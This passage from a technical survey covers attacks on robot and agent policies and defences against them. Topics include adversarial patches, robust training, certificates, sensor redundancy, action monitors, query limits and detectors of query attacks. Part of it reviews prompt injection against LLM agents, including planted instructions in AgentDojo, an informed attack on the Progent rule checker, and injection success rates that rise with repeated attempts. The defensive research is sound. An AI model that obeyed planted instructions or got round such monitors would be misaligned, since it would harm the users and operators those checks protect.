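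Training can reduce such policies' sensitivity to the arm's starting position. *ΔWAM* (2026), which trains a policy to focus on prediction errors that matter for its actions, reports 96.2% success with altered starting positions on the same benchmark and 87.8% overall. Changes in camera viewpoint remained difficult.

A policy can also score well under natural variation because it makes little use of the input being varied. This is apparently why rewording the instruction did little harm to many policies in *LIBERO-Plus*. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one set of tasks with no instruction at all. When the instruction was changed to name a different object, success fell nearly to zero because the arm usually carried on with the original task.

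Disturbances also interact. *LIBERO-Plus* applied two at once to OpenVLA-OFT, and the policy did worse than its results on each one alone would predict if the effects were independent. An adversary who can combine changes may therefore succeed against a policy that copes with each of them separately.

None of these benchmark scores measures resistance to an optimised attack. In *LIBERO-Plus*, π₀-FAST handled camera changes better than the nine other policies, yet the optimised patch in *Hidden in Plain Sight* made a π₀-FAST policy fail in every episode. The contrast is large, although the two studies may have used different versions of the policy.

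### When protection carries over

Protection against an adversary extends to natural changes when the adversary could have made the same changes, as was the case for the simulated cars. A policy trained against tiny changes to each pixel doesn't get this protection against a camera shift. Moving a white ball by one pixel on a black background changes some pixel values by the full 255, far more than an adversary limited to changes of 1 could.

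Training for natural variation protects against an adversary to the extent that it makes the policy less sensitive to the changes the adversary would choose. Training with independent noise does this to some degree, because the noise has a small component in every direction, including the most damaging one. Varying camera angles or friction gives much less reason to expect protection against an optimised patch. In either case, training on a random sample leaves rare failures that an adversary can search for.

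Robustness to natural variation and robustness to an adversary trade off when training makes a policy rely on different features instead of making it less sensitive overall. The policy may then resist the attacks used in training by depending more on overall brightness or the exact position of the image, which makes it more sensitive to natural changes in them. Including such changes in training can prevent this, as RobustVLA's results with rotated and shifted images suggest, but the designer has to know which changes to include.

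## What do robust training and certificates achieve?

Under known attacks, a robustly trained policy can earn several times the return of an ordinarily trained one. A certificate is a proof, sometimes statistical, that performance stays above a bound for every perturbation within a set limit. Certificates that cover whole episodes exist mainly for small games and control tasks. For larger robot policies, the available certificates bound how much an adversarial patch can change the arm's actions but do not prove that the arm will complete its task.

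### Penalising changes of action

The limit that Zhang and colleagues proved on an adversary's damage depends on how much the policy's action probabilities differ between a true state s and the false states in B(s). Their 2020 defence adds this difference to the training loss as a penalty:

L(θ) = L₀(θ) + κ Σₛ max D(s, ŝ), over all ŝ in B(s)

Here θ is the policy's weights, L₀ is the learning algorithm's ordinary loss, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. D measures how much the action at ŝ differs from the action at s. The penalty depends only on this difference, so the policy still has to learn from L₀ which actions are good.

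The form of D depends on the kind of policy. Under PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, the network outputs the mean μ(s) of a normal distribution from which the policy draws its action. If the covariance matrix C is fixed, then

D(s, ŝ) = ½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

For a single motor, this is half the square of the shift in the mean, measured in standard deviations. For a deep Q-network, what matters is whether the preferred action changes, so the penalty for each state becomes

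max{ max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }, over all ŝ in B(s) and all actions a other than a*

where a* is the preferred action at the true state. The penalty reaches its minimum once a* leads every other action by at least c at every permitted false state.

Each training step has to find the worst ŝ. For the PPO penalty, an ordinary gradient search cannot start from the true state, because D is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is zero too. Zhang and colleagues tried two solutions. One adds random noise to the search, but it may miss the worst state. The other, convex relaxation, replaces each nonlinear function in the network with straight lines that bound it from above and below. This gives an upper bound on D over B(s), though the bound may be far too high.

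The table gives average returns for three simulated robots. In each cell, the first number is the return without an attack and the second is the return under the strongest of five attacks.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 / 733 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Attacks during half the training steps | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| Penalty, noisy search | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
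| Penalty, convex relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

The penalty with noisy search roughly doubled the attacked return for Hopper and raised it almost sevenfold for Humanoid. It did not lower the ordinary return in these tests, and it raised Humanoid's by a quarter. With another learning algorithm, DDPG, the penalty slightly lowered the ordinary return on some tasks, such as Hopper, where it fell from 3,302 to about 3,100.

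These results probably overstate worst-case performance. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues found that an adversary trained over whole episodes could further reduce the returns of policies trained with the penalty. The theoretical limit offers little reassurance, because with γ at 0.99 it is informative for a policy with a single motor only if the mean action shifts by less than about 1% of a standard deviation.

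### Training the victim and the adversary in turn

Simply attacking the policy during training gave poor results in the table above. The attack used in that training was weak, lowering the ordinary Walker2d policy's return only from 4,620 to 4,589, while the strongest attack lowered it to 914. Yet the policies trained with the weak attack could hardly walk even when undisturbed.

The 2021 work by Zhang and colleagues replaced this fixed attack with an adversary that learns alongside the victim. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), repeats two phases:

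1. Hold the adversary fixed and run episodes in which the victim sees the adversary's false states. Update the victim to raise its return.
2. Hold the victim fixed and run more episodes. Update the adversary to lower the victim's return.

The victim's problem is harder than the adversary's because several true states can produce the same false observation. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the victim a network with memory and found it more robust than one without.

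The penalty makes the network less sensitive to small input changes, but it can leave a weakness in the policy itself. The exactly optimal policy in the grid with traps failed even though it used no network. ATLA addresses this weakness by training the policy against a learned adversary, which can teach it to keep away from traps when its reported position may be wrong. On four simulated robots, ATLA in some cases beat methods that used only a penalty, and Zhang and colleagues reported their best results from combining the two.

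The main drawback is the extra experience required. If the adversary trains for as many steps as the victim, the number of simulated steps doubles, and on a physical robot the adversary's half would consist of deliberately caused failures. The victim also trains only against the adversaries the procedure produces, so a new adversary may find a weakness that none of the earlier ones exploited, as with the humanoid runners of Gleave and colleagues.

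### Action attacks without a second agent

When the adversary alters actions rather than observations, training can do without a separate adversary. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, considered an adversary who can shift each number in the action by up to ε. They train an extra network, Q_adv, to estimate the return if the adversary makes the worst permitted shift δ at every later step:

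Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ min E Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ], over all δ of size up to ε

The outer average is over the next state s′, and the inner average is over the action a′ that the policy draws in that state. Because δ is added to the action, one can search for the worst shift using gradients through Q_adv. The search takes computing time but needs no additional episodes.

The policy then maximises a weighted mixture of the ordinary estimate and the worst-case one:

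ω Q(s, a) + (1 − ω) Q_adv(s, a + δ)

Suppose a robot arm can carry a bottle along the edge of a table or further in. The edge route has a return of 0.37 undisturbed and 0 under the worst motor error. The inner route has a return of 0.36 undisturbed and 0.35 under the worst error. The policy chooses the edge only if ω, the weight on undisturbed return, is above about 0.97. Even a small weight on the worst case therefore makes it choose the inner route, which lowers the undisturbed return by 0.01.

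The two goals often require opposite changes to the policy's weights. When they do, the version built on TD3, a learning algorithm for continuous actions, removes the part of each goal's gradient that conflicts with the other's. Nie and colleagues report that the trained policies better resist several kinds of action attack on continuous-control tasks and maintain their ordinary performance.

The procedure also provably converges to the best policy when the values are exact. If a learned Q_adv underestimates the harm from some shift, the policy trains against too weak an adversary. The formula fixes δ before the policy draws its random action, so an intruder on the motor cable who sees the actual command could do more harm to a policy that randomises than this adversary does.

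### Keeping the task possible

An adversary can also be too strong for the agent to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can lose nearly all its sensor readings in an open field and still recover, but the same loss on the bridge makes it fall. If the bridge is the only way to the goal and the adversary attacks there every time, the agent never receives the reward it needs to learn. Limiting all attacks to a strength the agent can survive on the bridge would make those in the field too weak to teach it anything.

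Their solution is to vary the strength of the attack with the situation. An attack is α-reward-preserving if a policy adapted to it could still earn at least

Q_worst + α(Q_clean − Q_worst)

where Q_clean is the best achievable return without an attack and Q_worst is the best achievable return under the strongest permitted attack. If these are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, the adversary may use only attacks that leave a return of 68 within reach.

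These best returns are unknown in practice, so Schott and colleagues estimate returns for a slowly updated copy of the victim. At each step, the procedure compares 40 possible perturbation sizes and finds the largest that meets the condition. It then draws the actual size at random, usually below that limit, and takes the direction from an existing gradient attack.

α also determines how cautious the policy becomes. According to the paper's analysis, a policy facing the worst reward-preserving attack switches to a safer action roughly when the gain in worst-case return exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in ordinary return. At α = 0.6, losing 10 points of ordinary return is worthwhile if worst-case return rises by more than about 15 points.

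Schott and colleagues tested the method on the simulated robot HalfCheetah by fine-tuning a trained policy for 30 million steps with false observations. They ran each setting three times. Training with perturbations of one fixed size made policies robust mainly at that size, while drawing the size at random protected them against a wider range. The best reward-preserving policy, with α at 0.6, earned more reward than the fixed-size and random-size policies at every perturbation size tested and without perturbations.

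This evidence is promising, but it comes from a single robot and doesn't yet include tests of attacks on the dynamics. The main comparison also used the same one-step gradient attack in training and testing, so it doesn't show how well the policy would perform against an adversary trained over whole episodes. An actual adversary also has no reason to weaken its attack at the bridge. If no policy could cross under full attack, training cannot solve the problem, and the designer has to restrict what the adversary can change.

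### A certificate for one decision

A proof that covers every attack within the budget is stronger evidence of robustness than resistance to every attack a researcher tried. The simplest proofs for large networks come from randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the method turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an input x, g makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs f on the noisy copies, and returns the most common answer.

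Suppose f gives answer A on a proportion p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. If an adversary moves x by a distance b, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies may leave the region where f answers A. The loss depends on the shape of that region. A result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the worst shape as a half-space whose flat boundary lies at right angles to the movement. The proportion answering A therefore cannot fall below

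Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − b/σ)

where Φ(z) is, as before, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Answer A keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means that b must be smaller than the certified radius:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. No change to x shorter than 0.58 can alter g's output, whatever method the adversary uses and even if they have the weights. The guarantee does not cover f, which may still make errors on inputs very close to x.

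In practice nobody knows p exactly. *SafeMed-R1* (2025), which applies smoothing to a model that answers medical questions about images, replaces p with a lower confidence bound calculated from the samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62 at the same σ. With 100,000 matching answers, the radius would be 0.95.

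It is hard to take this many samples during real-time control. A policy that takes a tenth of a second per image would need 100 seconds for 1,000 copies unless it processed many at once. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) supports an earlier finding that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual reduces the certified radius only slightly. It also extends smoothing to models that produce free-form output, by sorting each output into a discrete category such as a command to a service robot. The proof then requires a limit on how often outputs are sorted incorrectly.

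A radius of 0.58 covers very faint changes spread over a whole image, but not a visible patch. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows all 150,528 numbers to change by about 0.0015 each, less than half the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Changing each number by 0.5 in a patch that covers 1% of the image produces a change of length 19.4, more than 30 times the radius.

### Certificates for a whole episode

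One way to protect an episode's return is to certify every action in the episode, which means proving that no permitted perturbation can change it. The return then cannot change either. Zhang and colleagues measured how often convex relaxation could certify the actions of Atari policies when each pixel could change by 1 on a scale of 255. For ordinarily trained policies, they could certify none of the actions in any of four games.

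Certifying most actions does not certify a whole episode. If each action independently has a 99% chance of being certified, all 100 actions in an episode are certified only 37% of the time. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a method that instead follows every possible change of action and finds the lowest resulting return. The number of action sequences to follow can grow quickly, since 20 steps with two possible actions each allow about a million.

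Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certified the return directly, so that some actions may change as long as the outcome stays good. Their policy adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before acting. The adversary has one budget B for the whole episode and may divide it freely among the steps:

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B

where εₜ is the perturbation at step t.

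The proof for a single decision compares two noise distributions with the same shape and different centres. It does not carry over to a whole episode, because the policy's action at step 1 can reveal which way the noise pushed it, and the adversary can use this to choose the perturbation at step 2. For example, the adversary can push a robot arm further in whichever direction it drifted. The distribution of attacked observations over both steps is then no longer a shifted copy of the original, so the comparison fails.

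Kumar and colleagues filled this gap in three stages. They first showed that an adversary gains nothing by randomising. They then showed that, in the worst case over all policies and environments, adapting gives no advantage over spending the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. This works because Gaussian noise has the same shape in every direction, so only the length of the remaining perturbation matters. The final stage is a calculation in one dimension. If the policy succeeds with probability at least p when it adds noise and faces no adversary, its probability of success under attack is at least

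Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

| Success without an adversary | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 90% | 61% | 24% | 4% |

"Success" can mean any yes-or-no outcome of the episode, such as whether the return exceeds a chosen threshold. Applying the bound to every threshold gives a lower limit on the average return.

Kumar and colleagues showed that the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions by constructing a one-step game in which an adversary achieves it exactly. A particular policy may do much better than the bound. Their smoothed policies withstood an attack far better than the certificates guaranteed, but the researchers could not tell whether the certificates underestimated the policies' robustness or the attack was too weak.

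The method was tested on two simple control tasks, Cartpole and Mountain Car, and on the Atari games Pong and Freeway, using 10,000 episodes to estimate each certificate. In Cartpole and a one-point version of Pong, the smoothed policy's guaranteed average return was higher than the return an undefended policy earned under attack. The smoothed policy also runs at normal speed, because it acts on one noisy observation at each step instead of taking a vote over many.

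The certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong, possibly because the budget covers the whole episode. With σ = 0.25 and B = 2σ, an adversary who spreads the budget evenly over 100 frames of 84 by 84 pixels can change each pixel by only 0.0006, about a seventh of the smallest 8-bit step. If the realistic threat is a fixed-size change to each frame, B must grow with the square root of the number of frames.

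More noise gives a larger certified budget but makes the task harder for the policy. Suppose a policy succeeds 99% of the time with σ = 0.25, which guarantees a success rate of at least 63% under a perturbation budget of 0.5. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.5 improves this guarantee only if the policy still succeeds at least 91% of the time.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* extends certificates for observation attacks to exponential utility, a measure that can give extra weight to bad episodes. Average return can be high despite a few disastrous episodes, so a bound on exponential utility may be more useful when such episodes matter most.

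### Patches and the largest certified policies

The largest policy in the certification work described here is OpenVLA, with about 7 billion weights. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides certificates for OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π₀ and π₀.₅. Its threat model allows any pattern within one region of limited size in each camera image, so it suits printed patches much better than a limit on the perturbation's total length does.

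The method covers parts of the image with masks. Their positions overlap so that any patch up to the certified size lies wholly under at least one of them. For each decision, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Apply one mask i to the image and compute the action Aᵢ.
2. Add each mask j in turn as a second mask and compute the action Aᵢⱼ.
3. If every Aᵢⱼ is close enough to Aᵢ, execute Aᵢ and mark the decision as certified.
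4. Otherwise, repeat with another first mask. If none passes, execute the action from the first mask with the smallest recorded disagreement, without a certificate.

One of the second masks must cover the patch, although the procedure does not identify which one. The policy computes the Aᵢⱼ for that mask from an image with no attacked pixels, so a certified action is always close to one the adversary could not have influenced. The permitted distance depends on how much the same pair of masks changes the action in undisturbed episodes.

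This takes a lot of computation. With 64 masks, one of the study's settings, each decision requires at least 65 masked images and may require 4,160.

The table gives average results over the four sets of LIBERO tasks. The first number in each cell is the success rate under attack with the defence running. The second counts only successful episodes in which every decision was certified. Lu and colleagues had fine-tuned this version of OpenVLA on images with two masks.

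| Policy | Patch: success / certified | Altered object texture: success / certified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 94.0% / 82.5% | 70.3% / 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% / 94.0% | 78.0% / 76.8% |
| π₀ | 83.5% / 61.8% | 84.0% / 62.5% |
| π₀.₅ | 90.8% / 76.5% | 94.5% / 88.5% |

The certified percentages come from episodes under particular attacks. They show that the executed actions in those episodes were close to clean ones, but they are not guaranteed success rates against every patch. A different patch might cause the checks to fail more often, leaving the arm to act without a certificate. Inferring success from consistent actions also requires assuming that the arm completes the task whenever each of its actions is close to the one it would choose from some doubly masked clean image.

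In a small test on a physical arm, over ten trials, π₀.₅ succeeded in 90% without a patch, 40% with one, and 60% with the patch and the defence. Only 30% of trials were both successful and certified throughout.

Certifying larger patches also lowered success in simulation. In several of the comparisons, the certified patch was 38 pixels square, which is 2.9% of a 224-by-224 image. A certificate for that size would not cover the patch that Wu and colleagues used to study lasting damage, which took up 5% of the image.

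### What lies outside a certificate

A certificate covers every attack in its threat model, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It gives no information about input changes even slightly larger than the budget R, which may be harmless or may make the policy fail every time.

A certificate covers only the attack channels it specifies. Policy smoothing gives a guarantee against bounded changes to observations, which does not cover an intruder who alters motor commands. Corrupted training data needs a separate proof, and *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides one for a limited number of changes to the training set. Combining two such certificates does not automatically cover an adversary who attacks both channels at once.

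Other agents can make a policy fail without using any of the perturbation budget. The adversarial blocker that made a humanoid runner collapse left every observation accurate, so its perturbation had a length of zero. If Kumar and colleagues' method had certified the runner against ordinary blockers, the certificate would not have applied to this one, because the unusual blocker changes p itself. For the same reason, the certificate would not apply on a slippery floor if the simulator used to estimate p had no such floor.

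If the specification is wrong, a certificate can also guarantee the wrong property. If the reward is 1 whenever the bottle lands in the pot, a certified success rate of 91% includes episodes in which the arm breaks a glass on the way. A certificate that a classifier's answer stays the same is valid even if that answer is wrong.

Finally, the proof describes a mathematical procedure, and the code may differ from it. Both kinds of smoothing require noise that the adversary cannot predict or see before choosing the perturbation. If a programmer resets the random number generator to the same seed in every episode, an adversary can learn the noise in advance and cancel it. The policy would still behave normally in every ordinary test, but the certificate would no longer hold.

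## Which entry points can be removed or restricted?

A defender can make a robot arm safer without changing its policy's weights, by closing some routes of attack and making others harder to use. Extra sensors and limits on movement help against both adversaries and accidents, while query limits and secret weights help only against adversaries.

### Weighing the entry points

A metric from software security can help decide where to start. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, tried it out on mail and file-transfer servers, and Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, presented it in a journal. It has three steps:

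1. List the methods (pieces of code) that take in or send out data, the channels through which outsiders connect, and the stored data that outsiders can read or change.
2. For each item, divide the damage an adversary could do with it by the effort of gaining the access rights to use it.
3. Add up the ratios separately for methods, channels and data.

The table applies this to the arm. The scores, from 1 to 5, are invented for illustration.

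| Entry point | Kind | Damage | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera input | Method | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Typed instruction | Method | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Web interface that returns the arm's movements | Method | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Network link to the motors | Channel | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Downloadable weights | Data | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The totals are 9 for methods, 1 for channels and 3 for data. Requiring a hard-to-obtain account for the web interface might raise its effort to 4, which would lower the methods total to 7.5. Closing the interface would lower the methods total to 7.

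Manadhata and colleagues intend such totals only for comparing similar systems. The totals do not reflect code quality or include side channels, such as information leaked through timing. They also treat entry points as independent, which is misleading for a learned policy. The web interface cannot move the arm by itself, but *Hidden in Plain Sight* used queries to design patches for the camera. Closing the interface would therefore also reduce the damage an adversary could do through the camera.

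### Authenticated and redundant sensors

A camera can sign each frame with a secret key, so that the arm's computer rejects frames from any other source. This stops an intruder from replacing frames on the network, as long as the camera and the key are secure. It also catches frames that a bad connection has garbled. It doesn't protect against a poster placed in the camera's view, because the camera signs an accurate picture of the poster. Signing adds a modest burden, since someone has to manage the keys and the arm has to pause when a check fails.

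Redundant sensors measure the same quantity several times. If n sensors have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ/√n

Averaging four sensors that are each typically off by 2 mm gives a reading that is typically off by 1 mm. But an adversary who shifts k of the n readings by b moves the average by kb/n. If the adversary controls all four sensors, the average moves by the full b, so averaging does not reduce the shift at all. If b has no limit, an adversary who controls only one sensor can still move the average by any amount. For example, shifting one of the four readings by 40 mm moves the average by 10 mm.

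The median is safer. If at most two of five sensors are under attack, the median stays within the range of the honest readings, but if three are, the adversary can set it to any value. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) describes an honest majority as the fundamental assumption of methods that produce a single estimate.

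Detecting an attack takes fewer sensors than correcting for it. If two sensors that should match disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If sensors are accurate when not attacked and all measure the same thing, q + 1 of them can reveal an attack on up to q, but finding the true value takes 2q + 1. With only 2q, an attacker could make q sensors report the same false value, and there would be no way to tell them from the q reporting the true one. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation for Uniformly Observable Nonlinear Systems* (2018) gives the corresponding condition for sensors that each measure only part of the state.

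Some methods work even when most sensors are compromised. The set-based method needs only one uncompromised sensor at any moment, provided that the uncompromised sensors carry enough information to determine the state. It returns a set of possible states that is guaranteed to contain the true one. For the arm, such a set might place the bottle in either of two spots 30 cm apart. The arm should then stop, because it can't determine where to reach. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) reports exact reconstruction with more than half the sensors under attack, but only under further conditions. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) shows that when the sensors are also noisy, no method can guarantee a better estimate than the uncompromised sensors alone allow, because the adversary can blank out the others.

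Counting sensors also overstates protection when one attack can affect several of them, as when a single poster appears in every camera's view. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust in Resilient Distributed State Estimation* (2020) studies using different kinds of sensor, and a few especially well-protected ones, to reduce the number needed. For the arm, a scale under the table would add more protection than a third camera, because a printed pattern cannot change the bottle's weight. This approach requires extra hardware, and the arm stops whenever its sensors disagree, even if one is merely faulty.

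### Narrower inputs

A defender can replace free-text instructions with a menu of, say, 40 commands. Nobody can then misspell a command, add a distracting clause or type a jailbreak. An adversary with access to the menu can still pick a harmful command, and the arm can no longer do anything its designers left off the menu.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) describe a precedent from databases in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Attackers used to type commands into web forms, and the database would run them. Developers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, so that the database could not read the text as a command. Better recognition of malicious text had not been enough. A software agent that has to read e-mails and act on them cannot use the same solution, because ordinary language has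 no such structure.

Camera input can be restricted only slightly. Rounding pixel values to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file removes any change smaller than half a level, including some that worked against the Atari agents. It loses almost no useful detail, but an adversary allowed to change each pixel by a full level can work around it.

### Limits on actions

A separate controller can cap the arm's speed and force, and keep its gripper away from the edge of the table. It checks every command regardless of the cause, so it stops an unsafe command caused by a random spike as reliably as one caused by an attack. Narisetty and colleagues recall three requirements from the 1970s for such a monitor: it must check every action, resist tampering, and be small enough to verify.

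If the controller meets these requirements, it prevents the forbidden actions, but an adversary can still make the arm fail through permitted ones, such as staying still or putting the bottle in the wrong place. Every limit also rules out some useful work. For example, an arm that may not cross the table's edge cannot hand anyone a bottle.

The best evidence on how well such rules withstand an informed attacker comes from software agents. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a program that checks every action an agent tries to take against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules and can revise them during the task, but ordinary code enforces them. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small public model, and was tested on tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, which plants text in the agent's data to try to make it do something the user did not ask for.

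The researchers combined eight user tasks from each of three applications with every planted instruction and ran each combination three times. They also used their knowledge of Progent to write an attack meant to make the rule-writing model permit the harmful action. The first number in each cell is the share of attacks that succeeded, and the second is the share of the user's tasks the agent completed under attack.

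| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% / 31.9% | 1.9% / 31.9% | 3.7% / 31.0% |
| Messaging | 58.3% / 47.5% | 10.8% / 20.8% | 4.2% / 19.2% |
| Office work | 0% / 56.3% | 0% / 28.5% | 0% / 27.1% |
| Average | 25.8% / 45.2% | 4.2% / 27.1% | 2.6% / 25.8% |

Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth of the number without it, and attackers who knew about the defence did no better on average. But the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a defence, yet Progent still halved the number of tasks completed.

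The informed attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the harmful action as routine also made the planted text less persuasive to the agent. They did not try an automatically optimised attack, or one that reaches its goal using only permitted actions. The study is also small, has not been peer reviewed, and comes from a company that builds security products on the same principle. However, its results agree with those of Progent's developers, who had found success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their own informed attacks on an agent with a stronger model.

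Other designs may reduce task completion less. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, reportedly completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. This approach would be hard to transfer to a robot arm. CaMeL can stop untrusted data from triggering a sensitive action, but every movement of the arm must depend on a camera image that anyone in the room can influence. The arm's controller can therefore restrict the arm's movements, but it can't prevent the arm from acting on untrusted data.

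### Fewer scores and fewer queries

A remote user may only need to know whether the arm has accepted a task, not the exact movements it plans. Withholding those movements makes the interface less useful to an adversary, but it also removes details that honest users could use to diagnose a fault.

Tests on image classifiers suggest that attackers need far more queries when they see only the chosen class instead of the probability of each class. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, report that one attack using these probabilities succeeded on 99.4% of small images, after an average of 112 queries. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations*, report that two attacks that see only the chosen class need 20,000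 to 35,000 queries. That is about 200 to 300 times as many, but the comparison is only a rough guide because the two studies set up their attacks differently.

If users need scores, a defender can distort them. Random noise is a weak defense because an attacker can reduce it by a factor of √k by averaging k answers to the same query. Javeri and colleagues instead alter the scores by a fixed rule. For each query, their method calculates how the scores depend on the input, then looks for new scores that would lead an attacker in an unhelpful direction. It keeps the top answer the same and limits how much the scores can change.

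The defence reduced the success rates of six attacks on a classifier of small images from 80%–99% to 1%–39% within 1,000 queries. On a classifier of larger photographs, the more successful of two attacks adapted to defences that alter scores succeeded 30.12% of the time. The unadapted attack succeeded 12.4% or 33.8% of the time on the same classifier, depending on how the test limited the size of the perturbation. Neither adaptation was specific to this defence, so an attack designed for it might do better.

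The method does not protect against an attacker who ignores the scores, because it never changes the top answer. Such an attacker needs more queries than one who uses the scores. The method also adds about 15% to the time per answer. It does not reduce accuracy, but on larger photographs it moved an average of 29 percentage points of probability between classes, which matters to anyone who uses the scores to decide when to trust an answer.

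A cap on queries can be combined with either measure. At 1,000 queries a day per account, the 204,800-query patch search in *Hidden in Plain Sight* would take 205 days with one account, but only about two days with 100 accounts. The cap also cannot apply to the arm's own control loop, which uses 36,000 queries an hour if it chooses ten actions a second. Only closing the interface to outsiders removes this channel, but it also ends all remote use.

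Limiting an attacker's attempts also matters for planted instructions. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which the company has since replaced. In coding tasks, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

### Detecting a search in progress

Most query attacks submit many slightly different versions of one input. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and searching it for such sequences. Later detectors share one history across all accounts, so that opening new accounts does not help the attacker.

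In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) developed attacks that learn from a detector's rejections how different two queries have to be to avoid detection. These attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against four detectors, the best of which had previously kept attack success rates near zero.

A stricter detector catches more attacks but also blocks more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these detectors. The trade-off is especially difficult for fixed cameras, because their consecutive frames look nearly the same. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both the false alarms and the weakness against adaptive attacks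 to comparing queries one pair at a time.

Lee and colleagues added a second check. After their detector picks out groups of similar queries, it tests whether the classifier's scores follow a trend over time, as they tend to when each query builds on the last. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged out of 100 of each kind, with 50 photographs per sequence.

| Detector | Attacks | Unrelated photographs | Noisy copies of one photograph | Camera stills |
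|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They also tested the first check against the method of Feng and colleagues. No attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, whereas the same two attacks beat Blacklight on 35% and 55% of the larger photographs. The test covered only 20 images from each of two collections and did not include an adversary who tries to hide the trend the second check looks for.

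The second check may also suit robots poorly. The scores showed no trend in the harmless stills, which came from surveillance footage. But as an arm approaches a bottle, its camera images and intended movements both change steadily, so normal operation could look like an attack. The arm's own camera does not need this check if outsiders cannot submit images through it, but a remote user streaming video from a similar robot could trigger the same false alarm.

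### Withholding the weights

Keeping the weights private prevents white-box access unless someone steals or leaks them. It has no effect on natural perturbations such as noise, blur or changes in friction. It also prevents other people from running or adapting the policy, and outside researchers lose their most efficient way to find its failures. Publishing the weights is irreversible, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

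Even if a policy's weights are private, an attacker can still use query attacks and transfer attacks. Keeping the weights private helps least when the policy is a fine-tuned version of a public model, as many robot policies are, because the attacker can use the public model as a substitute. OpenVLA, for example, served as a substitute for OpenVLA-OFT. To prevent this, a developer would have to start from a model that nobody else can download and give up the savings that public models provide.

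## Why do partial defences raise the cost of attack without ruling it out?

A claim of worst-case robustness holds only if the defence stops every attack in the threat model, while an attacker needs just one that works. Let c(a) be the cost of finding and using an attack a, and let S be the set of attacks that succeed. An attacker who knows all the options pays

C = min c(a), over all a in S

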